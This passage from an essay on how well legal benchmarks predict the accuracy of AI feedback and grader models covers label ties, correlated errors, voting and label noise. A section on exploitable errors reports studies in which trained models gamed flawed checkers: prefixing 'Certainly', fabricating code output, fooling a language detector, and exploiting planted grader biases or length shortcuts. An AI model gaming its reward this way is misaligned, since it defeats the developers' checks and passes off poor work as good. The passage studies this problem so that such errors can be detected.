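But a legal rule sorts cases into those that meet it and those that don't, while a feedback model has to say which of two responses is better. Sorting settles the label only if one response complies with the principle and the other doesn't. Suppose 80 percent of responses comply, and whether one response complies is independent of the other. Exactly one of the two complies in

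$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

or 32 percent of pairs. In the other 68 percent, the feedback model has to decide which response complies better or violates less, and legal benchmarks rarely ask that.

The real share may be even higher. Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 of their value-conflict requests and had three graders check five OpenAI models' answers to each. By majority vote, the graders passed all five answers to 76.1 percent of the requests and flagged all five answers to 1.1 percent, so a compliance check could distinguish between the answers to only about 23 percent. Even when the answers took very different approaches, the graders often accepted all of them, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Model Spec gives too little guidance on which acceptable answer is best.

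*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to turn verdicts into comparisons. Four models used passages in the prompt to answer questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. When the passages contained the answer, the researchers compared each pair of responses on four criteria in a fixed order: whether the response attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, whether it was legally correct, and whether it included the necessary conditions and exceptions. The first criterion where the two responses differed decided the preference. A laptop answer that left out the 15 percent deduction would probably lose on the fourth criterion.

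The researchers discarded the 2,380 of their 3,600 comparisons that ended in a tie. In Bai and colleagues' 2022 procedure, the feedback model had to give every pair a probability. The right label for a true tie is 0.50, and any other number reflects chance or a preference unrelated to the principle.

Comparing two answers can also make the job easier, because the feedback model doesn't need to find the exact point at which an answer breaks the rule. If one laptop answer promises a full refund and the other only fails to mention the deduction, the model can prefer the second without deciding whether that omission is misleading.

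### No court settles what the principle means

The correct answer to a legal test question often depends on a court having settled what the rule means. BusinessMart is a citizen of California because the U.S. Supreme Court chose the nerve-center test in 2010. A year earlier, careful lawyers in different parts of the country could have given different answers. Similarly, for most feedback models, no one has yet settled whether leaving something out makes advice misleading.

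He and colleagues list several other ways American law limits disagreement that Constitutional AI lacks. Higher courts review how lower courts read a text. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and courts can strike down laws that are too vague to guide behaviour. In Constitutional AI, a principle to be as helpful as possible can conflict with one to choose the response "less risky for humanity in the long run", and the procedure has no rule for which prevails. It also doesn't check whether a principle applies to a conversation.

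A developer can act as the court by adding rulings to the policy, as Berlin and Swanda did at Cisco. Until someone does, there may be no correct label, however good the model's legal reasoning.

### Whether skill at answering carries over to grading

Outside law, models that answer well also tend to grade well. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of various sizes on both tasks. The correlation between answering and grading accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. Large models are better than small ones at most things, which would produce some of this correlation even if the two skills were separate. The correlation is also of little help in predicting which of two models with similar scores grades better, and the first and fiftieth models on the LegalBench leaderboard are only 5 points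 apart.

A model can also fail to use what it knows. The researchers behind *S2J* (2025) found that problem-solving ability limits grading ability, but that models also misjudge answers to problems they can solve themselves. Suppose a model can solve 90 percent of cases. It grades 90 percent of those correctly, and it guesses between two responses on the rest. Its grading accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

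If the feedback model correctly graded every case it could solve, its accuracy would be 95 percent. Both versions of the model would have the same legal score.

Grading also gets worse on questions that are hard for the grader. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a test in which a large model compared answers a smaller model had written with and without a user's feedback. The large model preferred the answers written with feedback 87.7 percent of the time on queries where it could improve its own answer unaided, but only 72.2 percent on queries where it needed the feedback.

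#### The evidence from law

The closest legal study is *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether grader models chose the better response in 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing correctly in 86.9 percent of pairs. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, chose correctly in 74.7 percent, and Qwen3-8B, a general model, in 75.7 percent.

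The gap between LegalOne and Qwen varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. LegalOne was 7 points better on pairs that tested legal knowledge and almost 16 points worse on pairs of drafted legal documents, though there were only 124 pairs of drafts. Its legal training may have helped it check facts without helping it compare long texts. Huang and colleagues conclude that solving legal tasks and evaluating legal responses "are not necessarily related capabilities". One specialised model is weak evidence for that, and they don't compare the graders' own scores on legal tests with their grading scores.

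Three of their graders also took the Chinese case test that Shi and colleagues designed, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Marks for legal reasoning (%) | Better response chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.4 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 74.6 |

The three models rank in the same order on both tests, but that would happen by chance one time in six. In the Thai study, the three models with the best exam marks also agreed most closely with the examiners, though that comparison covered only eight models and 15 essays.

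No published study appears to have scored the same models both on legal tests and on judging AI responses against written principles. Predicting the second from the first therefore rests on analogy, supported by the general pattern outside law. A good test could follow *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which compares answering and grading on the same questions and adjusts for whether the graded answer was right. A legal version would ask a model whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, then ask it to grade other models' answers to that question.

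There is more direct evidence that one narrower skill, checking whether a text supports an answer, carries over between subjects. Franzone and colleagues trained two small models on general examples of this task, none of them legal, and both improved on legal examples. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved on American legal questions, by 16.2 points on a set about housing statutes. A feedback model needs this skill when it checks the laptop answer against the shop's policy. But the models in the study started out as weak graders, so it doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain.

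### Clear cases in the test, close cases in training

Legal benchmarks mostly contain cases with an agreed answer, and tests of legal graders also use filtered cases. Huang and colleagues kept a pair of responses only if the better one scored at least 10 percent higher and a human checker agreed with the automatic scores. Even so, when two people independently rechecked a sample, they agreed on only about 79 percent of pairs, counting ties.

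The effect of such filtering is easy to calculate. Suppose 70 percent of a feedback model's pairs are clear and it labels 95 percent of them correctly. The other 30 percent are contested, and it matches the developer's intention on 60 percent of those. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.845$$

or about 85 percent. A benchmark without the contested pairs would report 95 percent.

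The better responses in Huang and colleagues' benchmark were also longer, averaging 643 units of length against 482 for the worse ones, and were almost twice as long in tasks such as predicting a criminal sentence. A grader that preferred longer responses would therefore have earned some credit. Reference answers also raised most graders' scores, from 86.9 to 91.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 80.5 to 88.7 percent for GPT-5.2. The scores without reference answers are the relevant ones for a feedback model.

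The responses that a feedback model compares often come from a single model, which may be closely related to the feedback model. In *GDPval* (2025), a test on professional tasks, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed less with human experts when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. The paper cites evidence that models favour their own responses. The quality of the work could also explain part of the lower agreement, because human experts agreed with each other less on the strongest models' work too. Both explanations suggest that a legal benchmark, whose wrong answers often come from weaker models, overstates how accurate a feedback model is on the pairs used in training.

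### Errors in several conditions

Suppose a principle has three conditions, and a response violates it only if it meets all of them. A feedback model judges each condition correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. It gets all three right in

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

or about 86 percent of cases. Independence matters a lot here. If the model made all its errors on the same hard cases, the figure would be 95 percent, and if its errors never overlapped, it would be 85 percent.

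The share of correct verdicts can be higher than the share of correct reasoning. When a response really does meet all three conditions, the model has to get all three right, so it catches about 86 percent of violations. When a response meets only two, the model wrongly finds a violation only if it misjudges the third and gets the other two right, which happens in

$$0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.045$$

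or 4.5 percent of cases. Its verdict is right 95.5 percent of the time, although it judges every condition correctly only 86 percent of the time. About one in ten of these right verdicts therefore contains a mistake about a condition, much like the right answers with flawed reasoning in the German and Korean studies. This feedback model also lets violations through about three times as often as it flags a compliant response that falls one condition short.

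### Five votes and the same mistake

Asking the same question several times helps only if the errors vary. Suppose a feedback model is right 80 percent of the time and the developer takes the majority of five answers. If the errors are random, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.942$$

If the model instead fails on the same 20 percent of cases every time, a majority vote is still right only 80 percent of the time. Most models probably fall between these extremes.

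| Cases the model always gets wrong | Accuracy of one answer | Accuracy of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |

A single accuracy score doesn't show which row describes a model. On the spacecraft statute, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at each of seven scenarios, so those scenarios are the worst kind of case.

Votes from different models help less than their number suggests. If $k$ graders' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

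$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine graders were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, when fewer than one item in the whole set should have had that result if their errors had been independent. About half of these shared mistakes were wrong findings of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5 percent of items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were worth about 3.5, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors. Neither study tested law, but the three models' errors on the bar exam overlapped too.

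### What wrong labels do to the trained model

A preference model learns from many thousands of labels, so it can tolerate many random mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), an early study, found that training on preferences still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong. Below a 30 percent error rate, adding 10 points of error lowered performance by less than 10 points, but above 40 percent the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points.

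More recent work concerns a related method in which a program or grader model marks each response right or wrong and the assistant trains directly on those marks. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such marks. If a grader approves bad responses at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects good ones at rate $\rho^-$, the average reward for a good response exceeds that for a bad one by

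$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+$$

A grader that approves 10 percent of bad responses and rejects 20 percent of good ones has a $J$ of 0.7, which is 1 minus the two error rates. Good responses still earn more on average, so the assistant still improves, but more slowly. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed at 30 percent, so tolerance for random errors varies by model.

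#### Errors that the assistant can exploit

Systematic errors can do more harm, because an assistant can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They built different errors into the program that checked the answers.

Random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting correct answers had a similar effect, even when the program rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to fool the language detector. Wrong approvals were more dangerous. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model started its answers with that word and stopped improving early, although most of its arithmetic was correct. When the trigger was "python",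 the model wrote text that looked like code, made up the output, and got almost every sum wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measured before training whether responses containing a trigger were better or worse than average. Common triggers led to a plateau if they came with better answers and to collapse if they came with worse ones. The initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. In another test, narrowing the range of wrong answers that the program accepted to one side of the true value made the results worse.

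The task was simple arithmetic and the researchers chose the errors, so natural errors may be milder. Gupta and Joshi describe software tests that approved some wrong programs and inflated the training reward but didn't lower accuracy on new problems. Their survey mostly leaves out preference models. In the 2022 procedure, a feedback model's error reaches the assistant only if the preference model learns it. Random errors should mostly average out at that stage, but the preference model can learn a consistent mistake.

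Accurate labels can't make up for a poor principle. In a study of medical rubrics that Gupta and Joshi cover, a strong grader didn't make the growing errors that a weak one did, but graders without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of the prompts.

### Why a right label may fail on new responses

Because a label doesn't record the reason behind it, a feedback model can score well by using a shortcut. Suppose the longer response is the more honest one in 90 percent of the first training pairs. A feedback model that always picks the longer response would then label 90 percent of those pairs correctly.

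The preference model could learn from these labels to reward length, and the assistant would then write longer answers. Some would explain the deduction, and others would add a friendly paragraph about how easy returns are. If length were unrelated to honesty in these new responses, the feedback model would be right only half the time, even though it would still be applying the same rule.

Gupta and Joshi report several measurements that fit this pattern. One grader, working without reference answers, rejected 68 percent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. During training with a weak medical grader, the share of newly credited criteria that the response hadn't met rose from 39 to 65 percent. When researchers planted eight biases in graders, models learned to exploit six within 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two. It therefore matters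 how easily an assistant can stumble on a shortcut, as well as whether the shortcut exists.

A developer can detect such a shortcut, which scoring only conclusions would miss, by changing one fact. For example, they can add a sentence about the deduction to the shorter laptop answer and see whether the label changes.

### Predictions by type of principle

The wording of a principle should affect reliability more than its subject does. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) supports this. Its grader models ranked answers to structured questions in roughly the right order, but their ranking of essays was unrelated to the human ranking, even when they had a marking scheme.

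The table sets predictions from the legal results beside the direct tests on AI policies.

| Type of principle | Example | Prediction from legal results | Direct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible fact | "State the return deadline in days" | Reliable | Little disagreement where a short definition settles the case |
| Several required conditions | A real target, hostile intent and targeting behaviour | Mostly reliable in strong models, with errors adding up | Listing the conditions sharply reduced disagreement, but the smallest model ignored exclusions |
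| Exceptions | "Do not share private data unless the user has authorised it" | Repeated errors, mostly in weaker models | Moving the exception changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts for three small graders and none for the largest |
| Many clauses | A policy of several thousand words | Missed clauses | One grader passed a loan answer without addressing a relevant section |
| Open standard | "Do not give misleading advice" | Reliable on clear cases, unsteady on close ones | Five graders often split on 20 of 56 principles |
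| Competing aims without weights | "Less harmful, but not preachy" | Each model fairly steady, but different models disagree | Kappa of 0.42 for three graders on the Model Spec |

The results of the direct tests mostly match the predictions, but the tests measured agreement or changes in verdicts, so they don't show how accurate the labels were. The results also differ from the legal results in two places.

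GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the law closely in the experiments with judges, but all five graders that He and colleagues tested leaned towards broad readings of principles. Both findings can be true, because not being swayed by a sympathetic defendant is different from deciding what a vague phrase covers, and the studies used different models. A developer who expected a literal reading of "do not give misleading advice" because of the legal experiments would probably be wrong.

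The legal results also suggest that rewording a principle should mainly change verdicts on close cases, but the small graders that judged AI agents didn't follow this pattern. A developer therefore has to test the exact wording of its own policy.

Models often miss omissions in legal work, such as a condition that an answer never mentions. This suggests that a feedback model may regularly approve answers like "Yes, you have 30 days" that leave out a condition, though nobody appears to have tested this. The prediction matters more for training than the others because an assistant could readily learn to exploit the error. Leaving something out is easy, and it makes an answer shorter and more pleasant to read.
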